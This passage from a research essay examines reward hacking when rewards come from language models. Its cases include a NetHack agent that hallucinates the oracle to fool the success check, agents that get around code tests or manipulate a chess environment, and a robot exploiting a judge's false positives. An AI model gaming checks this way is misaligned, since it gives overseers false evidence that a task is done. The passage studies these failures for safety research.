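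4. Wait until the hallucination makes the monster look like the oracle.

The program that checks for success only detects whether a nearby character looks like the oracle, so it declares the task complete.

| Training reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Never found the oracle |
| Motif's reward alone | To survive and explore, without finding the oracle |
| Both, with the usual prompt | To hallucinate the oracle |
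| Both, with a reworded prompt | To go down the dungeon and look for the oracle |

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to unacceptable behaviour when an agent optimises them together. The task reward contained a loophole, but an agent trained on it alone never survived long enough to use it. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone learned to survive but had no particular reason to hallucinate. Training on both rewards gave the agent the ability to survive and a reason to hallucinate. Evidence that each reward is safe by itself therefore doesn't show that their sum is safe. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

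The weights of the two rewards help explain why Motif's preferences didn't prevent the trick. According to the paper's settings, training multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1. Finding the oracle was therefore worth 500, while a message that scored one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1 on its first appearance. Discounting shrinks the 500 while success is still thousands of steps away, so Motif's reward could shape the early game but hardly counted near the end.

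Motif's reward may even have helped the agent find the trick. Its highest-ranked messages include two in-game prompts about whether to eat a corpse. Ranking these highly makes sense in NetHack, where characters need food, but it might have made the agent more willing to eat a yellow mold. Llama 2 finished labeling before this agent began training, so it never evaluated the routine. It might have labeled the routine a failure if given a full description.

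The reworded prompt meant almost the same as the original and made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximising the game score, but on the oracle task it determined whether the agent cheated. A designer who tried only one wording would not have known the other behaviour was possible, and reading the two prompts does not reveal which is safer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related problem in robotics, where paraphrases can lead a vision-language model to give contradictory rewards for the same behaviour.

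Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole with a version of the task called oracle-sober, in which success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards with the usual prompt still solved it, though less often than before, so Motif had also given the agent skills that were useful for the honest solution. The fix was simple, but it required someone to watch the agent and understand what it was doing.

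Turning Motif's reward into a potential would not have fully solved the problem, although *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends potentials for rewards of this kind. A potential preserves the best policy under the task reward, even if that policy exploits a loophole. If hallucinating the oracle is easier than reaching her, it may already be the best policy under the task reward, and a good potential would help the agent discover it faster.

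### Hazards that people don't face

Human writing describes human hazards, such as fires, falls and broken glass. It may contain much less about actions that only a machine can take. A person who has to find the oracle knows that hallucinating it doesn't count, and has no reason to write that down. *The Missing Half* (2026) mentions language-model agents that got around the tests meant to check their code, and others that manipulated the environment of a chess game instead of playing well.

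People write a great deal about cheating, such as in exams or by moving chess pieces when nobody is looking, and a language-model judge could extend these ideas to a program that edits its own tests. Newer models may also have been trained on text about reward hacking. But a machine's shortcut may not look like cheating in a caption. For example, "All tests passed" sounds like good news whether the agent repaired the code or deleted the tests.

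*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence that neutral wording makes models less cautious. The study placed language models in 72 simulated settings whose institutional rules only partly capture what society wants. The models refused mainly when prompts were explicitly harmful, and rarely when the prompt presented the task as ordinary reward maximisation. The study tested models as agents, but a model acting as a judge could miss the harm for the same reason if it read about a loophole in similarly neutral language.

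### Three meanings of "safer"

An agent can be safer in familiar settings without being safer on average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tasks are familiar. An agent trained on a hand-written reward causes a harm of size 1 in 10% of familiar tasks and a harm of size 10 in the unfamiliar one, for a total of about 110. An agent trained on a language-model reward causes a harm of size 1 in only 2% of familiar tasks but a harm of size 200 in the unfamiliar one, for a total of about 220. The second agent would look safer on a test made up of familiar tasks, even though it causes twice as much harm overall.

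The evidence that human priors make agents safer is strongest in familiar settings. Motif's agent killed its pet much less often than the agent trained on the game score. In text games, learned moral penalties reduced violations. The closest recent comparison with a hand-written reward is *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), which trained simulated cars on the environment's own reward, a language model's scores, and combinations of the two. Adding the scores to the environment's reward improved collision avoidance but also made the cars accelerate more cautiously and usually change lanes less often.

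How the rewards were combined mattered here too. When they were averaged instead of added, cars trained with Qwen3-14B scored 0.78 for speed on a highway, while cars trained on the environment's reward alone scored 0.68. A third method, which centred the model's scores before combining them, had mixed effects on success rates. A language-model reward can reduce a familiar kind of accident, but a designer has to check what it makes worse and can't assume that different ways of combining rewards will have the same effect.

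No experiment here measures average safety across the tasks an agent would actually face. That would require knowing how often unfamiliar situations arise and how much harm the agent does in them. A test of thousands of ordinary games or drives would probably miss a harm that occurs once in a million.

Most of the evidence is unfavourable under strong optimisation, when the agent searches thoroughly enough to find the reward's errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot had to assemble a nut while a vision-language model judged whether it had succeeded. The model often classified the attempt as successful too early. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The model's false positives were enough to cause this failure without a second reward.

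Giving the agent human knowledge as well doesn't guarantee that it will be safer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and had language models act in them. Even before further training, the models earned high visible rewards but did worse on hidden measures of safety. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models were competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. The visible rewards came from the environments, not a language model, so the result shows only that what a model has learned from people may not protect it from a flawed reward.

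One way to limit the damage is to optimise the reward less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a penalty for moving away from a reference policy can produce good behaviour despite a flawed reward, provided the reference policy is already good. A chatbot meets that condition more easily than a robot that starts with random movements. The penalty also discourages useful discoveries, so it would make an agent less likely to hallucinate the oracle but perhaps also less likely to reach her.

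A direct test of the safety argument would train the same agent on a hand-written reward, on a language-model reward, and on their sum, then count side effects and shortcuts at several points in training. If the language-model reward were safer only because the agent learned more slowly from it, its advantage should disappear once the agents were equally skilled, whereas the advantage should persist as training continued if human expectations still shaped the agent's behaviour after optimisation. The test would need to count side effects and shortcuts separately for the summed reward, because the agent that hallucinated the oracle was trained on two rewards that had each looked harmless.
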